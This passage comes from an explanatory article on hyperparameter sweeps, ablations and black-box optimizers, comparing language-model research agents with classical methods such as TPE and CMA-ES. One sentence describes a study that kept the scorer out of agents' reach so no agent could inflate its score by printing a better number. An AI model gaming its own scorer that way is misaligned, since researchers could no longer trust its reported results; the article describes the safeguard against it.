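# Hyperparameter sweeps and ablation studies run autonomously by AI research agents

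## What sweeps and ablations are, and how they fail

Hyperparameter sweeps and ablation studies are routine experiments in machine-learning research. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training a model, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step. A sweep repeats training with different hyperparameter values to find good ones or to learn how much the value matters. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Both take many similar runs, so they suit AI research agents, which are language models that write code, launch experiments, read the results and decide what to run next.

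### Training, validation and test data

A model contains many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on a set of examples. The learning rate is the hyperparameter that sets the size of those steps. If it is too low, the model is still far from its best when the run ends. If it is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss may rise sharply, which researchers call divergence.

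Low error on the training examples does not guarantee low error on new ones, so researchers divide their data. They compare runs on validation data, pick the best, and then measure it on separate test data. They need the second measurement because the best of many validation scores is partly due to luck. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, had two language-model agents design experiments on 1,500 dashcam videos, half showing a collision or near miss. Li used 80 per cent of the videos for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. The validation and test rankings agreed only in part, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. Google's tuning guide for practitioners, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, recommends using the test set only after the search for settings is over.

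Two runs with identical hyperparameters still give slightly different scores because the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the score varies by chance.

### A sweep of five learning rates

Suppose a researcher wants a good learning rate for a small language model and tries five rates with three seeds each, for fifteen runs. The validation losses in this table are invented for illustration, and lower is better.

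| Learning rate | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| 0.0003 | 3.28 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 0.001 | 3.21 | 3.24 | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| 0.003 | 3.23 | 3.20 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 3.95 | 3.54 | 3.70 |

The learning rate 0.003 had the lowest single loss, 3.20, while 0.001 had the lowest mean. The two means differ by 0.01, but the three seeds at 0.003 alone span 0.06, and a researcher who had run only seed 2 would have reported that 0.003 beats 0.001. These results justify choosing either of the two rates over the other three, but not claiming that 0.001 beats 0.003.

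The search space is the set of hyperparameters that may vary and the range allowed for each. Here it is one hyperparameter, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the best rates lie inside that range. When the best point lies near the boundary, Google advises widening the range and running the sweep again. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, followed such a rule while tuning a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, the loss fell from 2.254 at their base rate to 2.230 at twice that rate and 2.199 at eight times, and rose only at sixteen times. A sweep that ended at twice the base rate would have missed the best rate tested, which was four times higher.

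Trying every combination soon takes too much compute. Six hyperparameters with five values each make 15,625 combinations, even with only one seed per combination. Researchers therefore often let a classical optimizer, a search algorithm without a language model, choose the runs. Some of these algorithms sample at random, and others use the scores so far to pick the next setting.

### Why an ablated version may need its own learning rate

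Now suppose the winning setup includes query-key normalization, or QK normalization. A transformer scores how relevant one word is to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. QK normalization rescales both lists to a standard size so the scores cannot grow without limit during training. To find out what this component contributes, the researcher removes it, keeps the learning rate at 0.001 and compares the result with the baseline, which here is the full setup.

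Only one thing has changed, so the comparison looks clean. But QK normalization damps the very instabilities that a high learning rate provokes, and a rate that suited the full setup may be too high once the component is gone. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) contains a real case. Its experimenters retrained a language model of about 360 million parameters with and without QK normalization, at three learning rates, and recorded these final losses:

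| Learning rate | With QK normalization | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.496 | 6.334 |
| 0.0003 | 2.555 | 2.530 |
| 0.00003 | 3.102 | 2.713 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, which gave the best result overall, removing QK normalization raises the loss by 3.84, and anyone who saw only that result would call it indispensable. When each version gets its own best rate, removing it raises the loss by only 0.034, from 2.496 to 2.530. At both lower rates, the model does better without it. The experimenters concluded that QK normalization mainly acts as a stabilizer that permits a higher learning rate, which fits all six losses. It is harder to say whether the 0.034 difference is real, because they report one loss for each configuration and no spread across seeds.

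Google sorts the hyperparameters in such a study into three roles. The *scientific* hyperparameter is the one whose effect the researcher wants to measure, here the presence or absence of QK normalization. *Nuisance* hyperparameters, usually including the learning rate, need separate tuning for each version to make the comparison fair. *Fixed* hyperparameters stay constant, and the conclusion may not hold at other values. Researchers can't tune everything, so every ablation carries some caveats from its fixed hyperparameters.

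A small experiment can still handle them well. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) studied a subtle change to how QK normalization behaves during training. In paired runs, the change raised a small transformer's test loss by 0.060, and a gap persisted across learning rates, evaluation datasets and hardware. But the experiment could not resolve a difference once the normalization had a learnable scale, so the finding holds only for the form without one.

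In an ablation, Ndubuaku and colleagues removed a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each word position independently, and tuned the standard and ablated versions separately. With AdamW, the standard transformer led by 0.068 when each version used its best learning rate. Based on their sweep, the lead would have been 0.037 if both had used the ablated version's best rate, and 0.102 at double that rate. They warn that "a shared rate silently biases any comparison". Giving a new method more tuning than its baseline also biases the comparison.

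### The loop an agent runs

An agent running a sweep or ablation repeatedly proposes a change, edits the code or configuration, trains, scores the result, and keeps or discards the change. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), the agent reads a log of all earlier experiments and proposes a change to a single variable, with a written reason. It edits the code, checks that the new model stays within the size and compute budget, writes down what it is about to do, and submits one training job. When the job ends, the agent reads the main score from the training log and records it with a short interpretation. If the score beats the current best, the agent keeps the change as part of the new baseline. Otherwise, it reverts the change.

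Such cycles can continue for weeks. In a campaign, agents run a long series of experiments towards a single goal. Safdar and Saadeldin's campaign took about ten weeks and 150 jobs. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project applies the same cycle to short runs of a small language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of that design to its feedback, a single number that either improved or did not.

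Judging each run by one number is convenient, but it can lead an agent to keep or reject a change because of chance. In the invented sweep above, an agent that ran each rate once might keep 0.003 for its 3.20, then reject a real improvement because that run had an unlucky seed.

Running the cycle well takes three abilities, and an agent may have one without the others:

- *Search* is finding a good setting, such as 0.001 or 0.003 in the sweep, without wasting runs on hopeless ones.
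- *Faithful execution* is running the experiment that the plan specified. If the plan calls for removing QK normalization, the code has to omit it and leave everything else alone.
- *Sound inference* is drawing a conclusion that the results support. "Removing it costs 0.034 when each version has its own learning rate" passes; "the model cannot train without it" does not.

A good final score is evidence of good search, but little evidence of correct execution or inference. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent system for industrial recommendation models that checks execution and inference separately. Before training, structural tests and a language-model review compare the code with the plan and the research materials. If the code still fails after the allowed number of repair attempts, the round does not proceed to training. After training, the agent compares the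 results with a reference implementation and checks its explanation against the recorded observations.

### What people may still fix

"Minimal human direction" usually means that no human chooses the individual experiments. People may still have made many decisions beforehand, and five matter most.

People first set the goal. Safdar and Saadeldin wrote a brief that posed the scientific question and ruled out one family of designs. People also supply the scorer, the program that turns a finished run into the number used to rank it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the scorer outside the code that its agents could edit, so that no agent could raise its score by printing a better number. In a task that rewarded fast training, for instance, a separate script timed the training.

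The search space can be narrow or nearly open. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted 14 hyperparameters from a training script but set their ranges by hand (4 to 24 layers, for example). In another condition, their agent could rewrite anything in the script.

The budget limits single runs, the whole search, or both. Ferreira and colleagues allowed five minutes per run and 24 hours of training per search. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system in which all rounds share one time budget. When time runs out, the system outputs its best version so far. A person can also decide when to stop. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the user ends the search, typically after 50 to 200 iterations. Until then, the prompt forbids the agent to pause and ask whether to continue, and an automatic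 message restarts it if it stops.

The word "autonomous" covers campaigns both with and without human intervention while they run. Ning and colleagues report 1,197 trials in which no person chose a proposal, edited the code or repaired a failure, though they had set the prompts and divided the work among the agents in advance. Safdar and Saadeldin also left every individual experiment to their agent, but they recorded nine human interventions. One offered five example directions, and the agent's later proposals included adaptations of all five.

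### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure is an obvious one, such as when the program crashes, hangs, or runs out of memory. Agents handle these fairly well because the error message roughly identifies the problem. When runs in Li's campaign crashed or produced invalid numbers, the system passed the error record to a language model, which diagnosed the fault and proposed a patch. Of 64 such attempts, 52 worked the first time. Loud failures can also guide a search. Ferreira and colleagues scored their runs by validation bits per byte (val_bpb), a measure of a language model's prediction error on unseen text, where lower is better and a normal result was just under 1. They scored each out-of-memory crash as 100, which steered the optimizers away from that region of the search space.

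A run with a silent bug finishes and reports a plausible number that is wrong or measures something other than what was intended. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for testing models before training, includes a case in which a programmer adds a new output layer to an existing model and means to train only that layer, but the code mistakenly freezes it along with the old ones. Training finishes and a few minor parameters change, but the new layer never learns. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that such bugs are hard to detect automatically because the right output depends on the operation, the data and the context, so no universal test of correctness exists.

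Li's campaign had a silent bug in pooling, the step that condenses a model's outputs for the frames of a video into one summary. The agents could choose among four pooling methods, but the code always took the mean. Li writes the score of a run as *y* = *f*(*c*) + *ε*, where *c* is the configuration, *f*(*c*) its true quality and *ε* the chance variation. With a silent bug, the score is instead *y* = *f*(*g*(*c*)) + *ε*, where *g*(*c*) is whatever the code ran in place of *c*. Ranking scores doesn't reveal whether *g*(*c*) equals *c*, so a loop that does nothing else will run normally even if every run tests the wrong configuration.

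If the code ignores a setting, all its values look equally good, as they would if the setting did not matter. Similarly, if the code never removes a component, an ablation makes that component look useless. A bug that inflates the score is worse for a keep-or-discard loop, because the loop keeps the bug and builds on it. In Li's campaign, three silent misconfigurations affected about 8,975 of 10,469 experiments, and humans tracked them down.

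Catching such a bug takes information other than the ranking. One source is a sanity check, an automatic test that a run, model or result must pass before anyone trusts it. *torchtest2* flags the frozen layer by checking whether the model can memorize one small batch of examples, as a working model can. Another source is the log. If two runs share a seed, differ only in their pooling and return the same loss to the last digit, the code has almost certainly ignored the setting. An agent following a keep-or-discard rule records the second run as "no improvement" and goes on to the next proposal.

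## Automated search before language-model agents

Researchers had automated much of the work of a sweep before language-model agents existed. Software from the field of automated machine learning, or AutoML, chooses hyperparameters, and sometimes the type of model, without a person picking each run. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, a 2011 paper by James Bergstra and colleagues, still described tuning as traditionally "the job of humans", who do well when they can run only a few trials. Computer clusters made it possible to run many more trials, and algorithms then found better settings than people had.

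Researchers were slow to adopt these methods. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. At least 80 per cent of the papers at each involved hyperparameter tuning, but only 6 or 7 per cent used anything more elaborate than manual tuning, grid search or random search.

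### Grid search and random search

Grid search takes a few values of each hyperparameter and trains a model with each combination. Random search draws combinations at random from the same ranges. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that random search usually finds good settings in fewer runs than grid search. Their explanation is that the loss tends to depend strongly on a few hyperparameters and hardly at all on the rest.

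Suppose a search has nine runs to tune two hyperparameters, and the learning rate affects the results but weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, barely does. A three-by-three grid tries only three learning rates, each with three weight decays, so six of the nine runs add almost nothing. Random search tries nine different learning rates in the same number of runs.

Suppose the good learning rates fill a tenth of the range, in a band that could lie anywhere. The three evenly spaced learning rates in a nine-point grid hit the band about 33 per cent of the time. Nine random values hit it 61 per cent of the time, since the chance that all nine miss is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. The grid does better if both hyperparameters matter equally. If the good region is a square covering a tenth of the search space, an evenly spaced nine-point grid hits it about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 61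 per cent for nine random points.

Researchers rarely know beforehand which hyperparameters will matter. Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven hyperparameters of a small neural network on eight image datasets and estimated that between one and four of them mattered on each. The learning rate mattered on all eight, but the others varied. For example, the size of the network mattered on one dataset and the weight penalty on another. A grid designed for one dataset may therefore waste many runs on the next.

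An earlier team had tuned the same kind of network with grid searches averaging 100 runs per dataset. Random searches of eight runs matched or beat those grids. When Bergstra and Bengio widened the search space to include ways of preprocessing the data, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 runs to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more runs, it found better models than it had in the narrower space.

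Random search did less well on deep belief networks, a layered design popular at the time, with 32 hyperparameters. It matched an expert's mixture of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets and beat it on one. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* also reported that random search was unreliable for these networks, and got better results from methods that learn from earlier runs. Random search remains a common baseline, partly because it is easy to run unattended. No run depends on another, so the software can do them in parallel, skip any that crash and stop at any point.

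### TPE

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next setting. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which Bergstra and colleagues introduced in their 2011 paper, is a widely used form of it, available in the tuning packages Optuna and Hyperopt. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, sets out the procedure:

1. Train several randomly chosen settings.
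2. Rank the runs and split them into a small better group and a large worse group. With 20 runs and a cut-off of 15 per cent, three runs go into the better group and 17 into the worse.
3. Turn each group into a probability density over the search space, by placing a small bump on every setting in the group and adding the bumps together. A broad extra bump leaves some probability everywhere.
4. Draw candidate settings from the better group's density, and pick the candidate *x* with the highest ratio *r*(*x*) = *p*_better(*x*) / *p*_worse(*x*).
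5. Train that setting, add the result to the record and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The ratio is high where good runs are common relative to bad ones. A learning rate with a density of 0.6 in the better group and 0.3 in the worse has a ratio of 2. Another with densities of 0.4 and 0.1 has a ratio of 4, so TPE tries it next, although fewer good runs lie near it.

TPE tends to search close to its best results, and Watanabe shows that it explores more widely when the group of better results is smaller. It can also handle hyperparameters that exist only under some conditions, such as a setting for the third layer of a network that may have only two. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) also describes TPE as easy to run in parallel.

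### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, trains settings in batches and keeps a running description of where the good ones lie. In Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, each batch of *λ* settings comes from a bell-shaped cloud:

*x*ₖ ~ *m* + *σ* · *N*(0, *C*), for *k* = 1, …, *λ*

The mean *m* is the centre of the distribution from which the algorithm samples settings, the step size *σ* is its overall width, and the covariance matrix *C* describes its shape and tilt. After training models with a batch of settings, the algorithm ranks the settings and updates all three.

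The new mean is a weighted average of the better settings, often the top half, with the largest weights on the best. To update the matrix, the algorithm takes the step from the old mean to each of these settings, *y*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *m*)/*σ*, and blends those steps into the old matrix:

*C* ← (1 − *c*) *C* + *c* Σ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ *y*ᵢᵀ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of the setting and *c*, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the matrix changes. This simplified form leaves out some refinements, but it shows how each successful step stretches the cloud in the direction of that step. If the good runs pair large batches of training examples with high learning rates, the cloud becomes a tilted ellipse, and later runs change batch size and learning rate together. The step size grows when successive moves of the mean point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

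CMA-ES updates depend only on the ranking of the scores, so when Ferreira and colleagues scored an out-of-memory crash as 100, it had the same effect as any other last-place score. The algorithm works on numerical hyperparameters, so software must first encode categories as numbers.

CMA-ES also needs many runs. With 14 hyperparameters, it has to learn 105 separate entries in its covariance matrix alone. *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2016) compared it with TPE and other Bayesian methods on 19 hyperparameters of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. With 30 graphics processors working in parallel and 30 minutes of training per setting, TPE did well early, but CMA-ES overtook it after about 200 runs. In a second test, which trained settings one after another for five minutes each, TPE did best. Loshchilov and Hutter called this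 a toy example and their results preliminary, but later researchers still treat CMA-ES as a method for larger budgets. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026), a collection of 557,100 recorded searches, leaves it out because each search had only 100 runs.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving saves compute by abandoning bad settings early, whereas TPE and CMA-ES save it by choosing better settings to try. It trains many settings briefly, discards the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one remains. Despite its name, it often keeps a third of the settings in each round instead of half.

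Suppose full training takes nine epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Successive halving could train nine settings for one epoch, the best three for three epochs and the best one for nine. Each round costs nine epochs, so the search costs 27, against 81 for training all nine settings fully. (These figures assume that each round starts training afresh; resuming from saved models costs less.)

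The danger is that early results may mislead. A low learning rate can look worst after one epoch and best after nine, and successive halving would discard it in the first round. A gentler schedule would keep it, but could afford fewer settings. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, avoid having to choose by running several schedules, which they call brackets. Their formula gives these brackets for a maximum of nine epochs when each round keeps a third:

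| Bracket | First round | Second round | Third round | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 9 settings, 1 epoch | 3 settings, 3 epochs | 1 setting, 9 epochs | 27 |
| Moderate | 5 settings, 3 epochs | 1 setting, 9 epochs | | 24 |
| No early stopping | 3 settings, 9 epochs | | | 27 |

The three brackets try 17 settings in a total of 78 epochs, enough for only eight full runs. The last bracket is ordinary random search, which protects against misleading early scores.

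Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on an image-recognition network with eight hyperparameters and three datasets. They ran each search ten times, each time with a budget equal to 50 full training runs. Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. On house-number images, however, SMAC, a Bayesian method, did better than Hyperband once it also had a rule for early stopping. On the other two datasets, repeating only the most aggressive bracket worked better than running the full set of brackets.

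Hyperband still draws its settings at random, without using past results to choose them. *DEHB* (2021) notes that Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, but in long searches can fall behind methods that learn from past results. Later hybrids, including BOHB and DEHB, keep Hyperband's brackets but replace the random draws with a method that uses past results.

### How the methods compare

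The Black-Box Optimization Challenge, organized by Turner and colleagues in 2020, was the clearest test of unattended search. Sixty-five teams submitted optimizers, which the organizers ran on 60 hidden problems, each combining a standard machine-learning model, a dataset and a measure of error. Every optimizer had 16 rounds of eight runs, 128 in all, and no person could intervene. A score of 0 meant doing no better on average than a single random guess, and 100 meant finding the best known setting every time.

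| Optimizer | Score | Random runs needed for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry (Huawei Noah's Ark Lab) | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| TuRBO, default settings | 88.9 | 2,756 |
| Hyperopt (TPE), default settings | 82.4 | 477 |
| pycma (CMA-ES), default settings | 78.7 | 220 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |

Sixty-one of the teams beat random search. The winner was 121 times as efficient as random search by this measure, partly because random search improves very slowly once it has found a decent setting. The winner's score was less than 18 points higher. TuRBO, a Bayesian method that searches within a region it widens or narrows as it goes, was the strongest of the organizers' example packages. A team from NVIDIA took half its suggestions from TuRBO and half from another free package, and scored 92.9, well above either one alone.

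The low rankings of TPE and CMA-ES apply to one implementation of each, with default settings and 128 runs. The problems also required little compute, since a whole search had to finish within 30 minutes. On a small language model, Ferreira and colleagues found that TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES all clearly beat random search, with TPE slightly ahead of the other two.

Larger benchmarks have since made it harder to name a best optimizer. Benjamins, Graf and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,336 tasks and 28 optimizer variants from nine families in *carps*. They selected small subsets to represent the full collection, then ran one optimizer from each applicable family on them with 20 seeds. The budget grew with the number of hyperparameters, and a task with nine allowed 140 runs. Many of the optimizers did not differ significantly, and one that was mediocre overall excelled on a particular task. Rankings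 in the first few runs sometimes differed greatly from the final ones, and mostly settled after 60 to 80 per cent of the budget. So there is a strong case for using some method that learns from its results, but which one to choose depends on the task and the budget.

### Software for ablations

All these methods look for one good setting. An ablation study has to estimate what each component contributes, so researchers must track many runs and compare the right ones. They often use one tool to tune hyperparameters, another to spread the runs over many machines and a third to collect the results. Fostiropoulos and Itti (2023) point out in *ABLATOR* that this is laborious and that early errors carry through to the analysis. For example, if a restarted run loses its original configuration without warning, the final table may list its score under the wrong component.

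Their software, ABLATOR, handles all the stages in one framework. It saves the state of the whole experiment so that the study can continue after errors and interruptions. It also produces the analysis directly from that saved state, so no one has to copy results between tools.

Fostiropoulos and Itti used it to study a transformer for tabular data. They examined six design components, eight model hyperparameters, three training hyperparameters and four preprocessing methods. They trained 2,337 models on 11 datasets and described the study as the largest ablation experiment of its kind. That is about 212 models per dataset on average, which is still a small fraction of the possible combinations. If each of the 17 components and hyperparameters had only two possible values, there would be 131,072 combinations per dataset, before counting the preprocessing methods.

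ABLATOR can organize the records, but people still have to decide what counts as a component and write the code that removes it. In newer systems, a language model does some of that work. *AblateCell* (2026), for example, presents an agent that reproduces the published results of three biological models and then generates ablations of their code.

### What people still supply

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes standard Bayesian optimization as a fixed policy. Before the first run, people choose the statistical model, the rule for picking the next setting, the bounds of the search and the outcomes to optimize. Some of these may change during the search, but only by rules written in advance. A person tuning by hand can revise any of them after seeing an odd result.

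People build much of their own knowledge into the search space. In the 2020 challenge, it specified which hyperparameters to vary on a logarithmic scale, and even the random baseline benefited from that. The organizers had hidden the hyperparameters' names, and when they reran the entries with the names visible, four teams whose optimizers could reuse good settings from similar problems improved greatly. More ambitious AutoML systems also choose the type of model, but from a list that people wrote. Li and colleagues used one such list in their tests, with 15 kinds of classifier, 18 preprocessing methods and 110 hyperparameters.

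People also divide the data into training and validation sets. Bergstra and Bengio note that a validation score is an unbiased estimate only if the validation data are independent of everything used in training. If the validation set contains near-copies of training examples, the search will favour settings that lead the model to memorize.

To use Hyperband, a researcher writes one function that draws settings from the search space and another that trains a model with given settings for a given time and returns its validation loss. The second function contains the model, the training procedure and the scorer, and Hyperband receives only the loss it returns.

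This division of labour persists in recent work. *ExaTune* (2026) presents software that searches hyperparameter grids exhaustively. Its developers wrote the software with the help of a coding agent, but they state that people alone designed the experiments, defined the grids and interpreted the results.

### Why a search exploits a faulty scorer

Hansen defines black-box optimization as a search in which the scores of the settings tried are the only available information about the function. The methods above are so general because they require no information about the model beyond these scores. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish a real improvement from a scoring error.

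The reported loss is *s*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the loss that a correct scorer would report for setting *x*, and *b*(*x*) is the error that a bug adds. If *b* is the same for every setting, the ranking does not change, and the search still finds the right setting but reports the wrong loss. If *b* varies, minimizing *s* can favour the wrong setting. For example, a setting with a true loss of 3.40 and an error of −0.30 is reported as 3.10 and beats a setting with a true loss of 3.21 and no error. TPE then puts it in the better group and samples more settings like it, CMA-ES moves its mean towards it, and successive halving gives it more training. A stronger optimizer makes this problem worse because it finds the settings with the most favourable errors sooner.

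A search can fail completely if the scorer mistakenly uses the training data, as happens with the *k*-nearest neighbours classifier. This classifier labels each example by a vote among the *k* most similar training examples, and *k* is the hyperparameter to tune. With *k* = 1, the most similar training example to each training example is itself, so the error is zero (unless identical examples have different labels). Every method in this section will therefore choose *k* = 1 if it tries it, however badly the classifier does on new data.

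*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats scoring on training data as an extreme form of overtuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines the ordinary form, in which the scorer works correctly but a long search picks a setting that scored well partly by luck. Separate test data can expose both problems if the code for the final test is sound. If that test calls the same faulty scoring function as the search, its score may contain the same error and appear to confirm the result.

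## Language-model agents against classical optimizers

A language model has learned from its training text which settings usually work, so an agent might find a good one in fewer runs than a classical optimizer, which uses only scores. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving both methods the same task and budget. The results depend on the number of runs allowed, the starting point and whether the agent may edit code.

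### Nine methods on one small language model

Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods on the training script from Karpathy's autoresearch project, which trains a language model of about 50 million parameters. They ran each method with three seeds and gave each search 24 hours of training on one GPU. Every search started from Karpathy's default settings, which score a val_bpb of about 0.991.

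The 14 hyperparameters in the search space set the model's depth and width, the batch sizes, four learning rates and their schedule, the weight decay, and how far back in the text each layer can look. TPE, CMA-ES, SMAC and random search were all run on this space, as were three methods that used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model. In the simplest of the three, called the confined agent here, the model read the record of earlier runs, including crashes, and replied with a value for each hyperparameter.

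Ferreira and colleagues also tested two versions of LLAMBO, a 2024 method that uses a language model inside Bayesian optimization. The prompts list earlier settings with their scores, and the language model estimates how well new settings would perform, which a statistical model normally does. One version was the team's own reconstruction of the original design, and the other was a public version written for Optuna.

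The code-editing agent had no fixed search space. It received the best training script so far and the record of earlier runs, and returned a complete new script. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. Ferreira and colleagues also ran Centaur and the code-editing agent with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Best val_bpb (mean ± standard deviation) | Runs that ran out of memory |
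|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
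| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Confined agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Within the fixed search space, the classical methods clearly outperformed the confined agent. TPE beat it by 0.0136, about twelve times the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance gap between two such averages). The confined agent also did worse than random search.

Editing code helped a lot, but only with a capable model. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 0.9910, no better than the defaults. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote scripts that failed in 87 to 94 per cent of runs. With Qwen3.5-27B the agent reached 0.9814, but the classical methods reached a similar score about four times as fast.

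Ferreira and colleagues concluded that code editing narrows the gap to classical methods without closing it, even with Claude Opus 4.6. Their data cannot show that a gap remains. Opus scored 0.9770 and TPE 0.9768, which is a tie, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.0019 with three seeds. Even the 0.0046 difference between TPE and the Qwen3.5-27B code editor is only about 1.6 standard errors. The two methods also had different search spaces, since TPE could change the architecture only through its 14 hyperparameters, while the agent could rewrite all of it.

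### Do memory failures explain the losses?

According to Ferreira and colleagues, avoiding out-of-memory crashes mattered more than trying diverse settings. They write that the top methods all had crash rates of 16 per cent or less, and that the bottom four exceeded 36 per cent. But in their table, SMAC ranked third of the nine methods despite a crash rate of 36 per cent, and the confined agent ranked last despite a rate of 1 per cent.

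Crashes also took little time, since a run that exceeded the memory limit stopped within 30 seconds, so a search with many crashes started more runs. Random search averaged 568 runs, of which about 250 finished, while TPE averaged 317, of which about 282 finished. Another 32 completed runs would have brought random search level with TPE's total, but would hardly have helped it so late in the search.

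A high crash rate suggests that a method has not learned which parts of the search space to avoid. Ferreira and colleagues argue that language models of this size fail to keep track of those parts over a long search. The original design of LLAMBO is fair evidence for this, because its prompts included the crashes and it still ran out of memory almost as often as random search. The Optuna version doesn't test the argument, because it hides failed runs from the language model.

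The confined agent's problem was instead that it barely left the defaults. With every hyperparameter's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its settings had an average standard deviation of 0.035, compared with 0.196 for TPE and 0.273 for random search. It completed about 286 runs and improved val_bpb by less than 0.001. With the 0.8-billion-parameter model, it ran out of memory in 16 per cent of its runs instead of 1 per cent, but it stayed just as close to the defaults and scored almost the same, 0.9908.

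The experiment is also limited to one task. The agents had no tools, so they could not look up papers or run analyses of their own results, and Ferreira and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. They also did not count the time language models spent composing proposals towards the 24 hours, which favours the agents. Newer models have since surpassed all those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do now.

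### Centaur

Centaur gives the language model a minority of the decisions and shows it what CMA-ES has learned. Each run goes as follows:

1. CMA-ES draws a candidate setting from its current distribution.
2. In 70 per cent of runs, Centaur trains with that candidate unchanged.
3. In the other 30 per cent, the language model sees the candidate, the mean, step size and covariance matrix of CMA-ES, the five best settings so far and the last 20 results. It can accept the candidate or replace it.
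4. The training run produces a score.
5. CMA-ES updates its distribution with that score, even if the language model chose the setting.

Ferreira and colleagues picked CMA-ES because its state is easy to put into a prompt. The mean, for instance, is a set of hyperparameter values that a language model can read.

On the trials assigned to it, the language model almost always replaced the candidate proposed by CMA-ES. The 27-billion-parameter version did so every time, and the small version did so 95 per cent of the time. In one such run, CMA-ES had proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 and long-range layers throughout, meaning that every layer uses text from far back. The model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit graphics processors, chose short-range layers to save memory, and raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The run achieved the best score in that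 search up to that point.

The evidence that these interventions find better settings is weaker than the example suggests. In the one search that Ferreira and colleagues analysed, the language model chose 88 of the 275 runs (32 per cent), and those runs produced 6 of the 24 new best scores (25 per cent). Its choices set new records slightly less often per run than those of CMA-ES. They may still have helped indirectly by moving CMA-ES's search distribution towards better regions, an effect that counting records does not measure.

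Centaur's lead at the top of the table is also uncertain. With Qwen3.5-27B it beat TPE by 0.0005, which chance could easily explain. With Claude Opus 4.6 the lead was 0.0029, a little over two standard errors, which is only suggestive with three seeds.

Ferreira and colleagues then varied the language model's share of the runs, using two seeds for each share other than 30 per cent. Between 10 and 50 per cent, the averages fell between 0.9744 and 0.9768, with no consistent trend. At 80 per cent, the scores worsened to 0.9849 with the small model and 0.9902 with the larger one. The latter is worse than random search and almost the same as the confined agent's score. A likely reason is that CMA-ES updates its distribution after every run, and when four runs in five come from a model that stays near the defaults, it gets little information about other settings.

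Ferreira and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES should keep majority control. Two seeds are enough to suggest that giving these language models an 80 per cent share is a bad idea, but the larger model's best average came at 50 per cent, so the results do not show which share is best.

### How much of the head start is the default setting?

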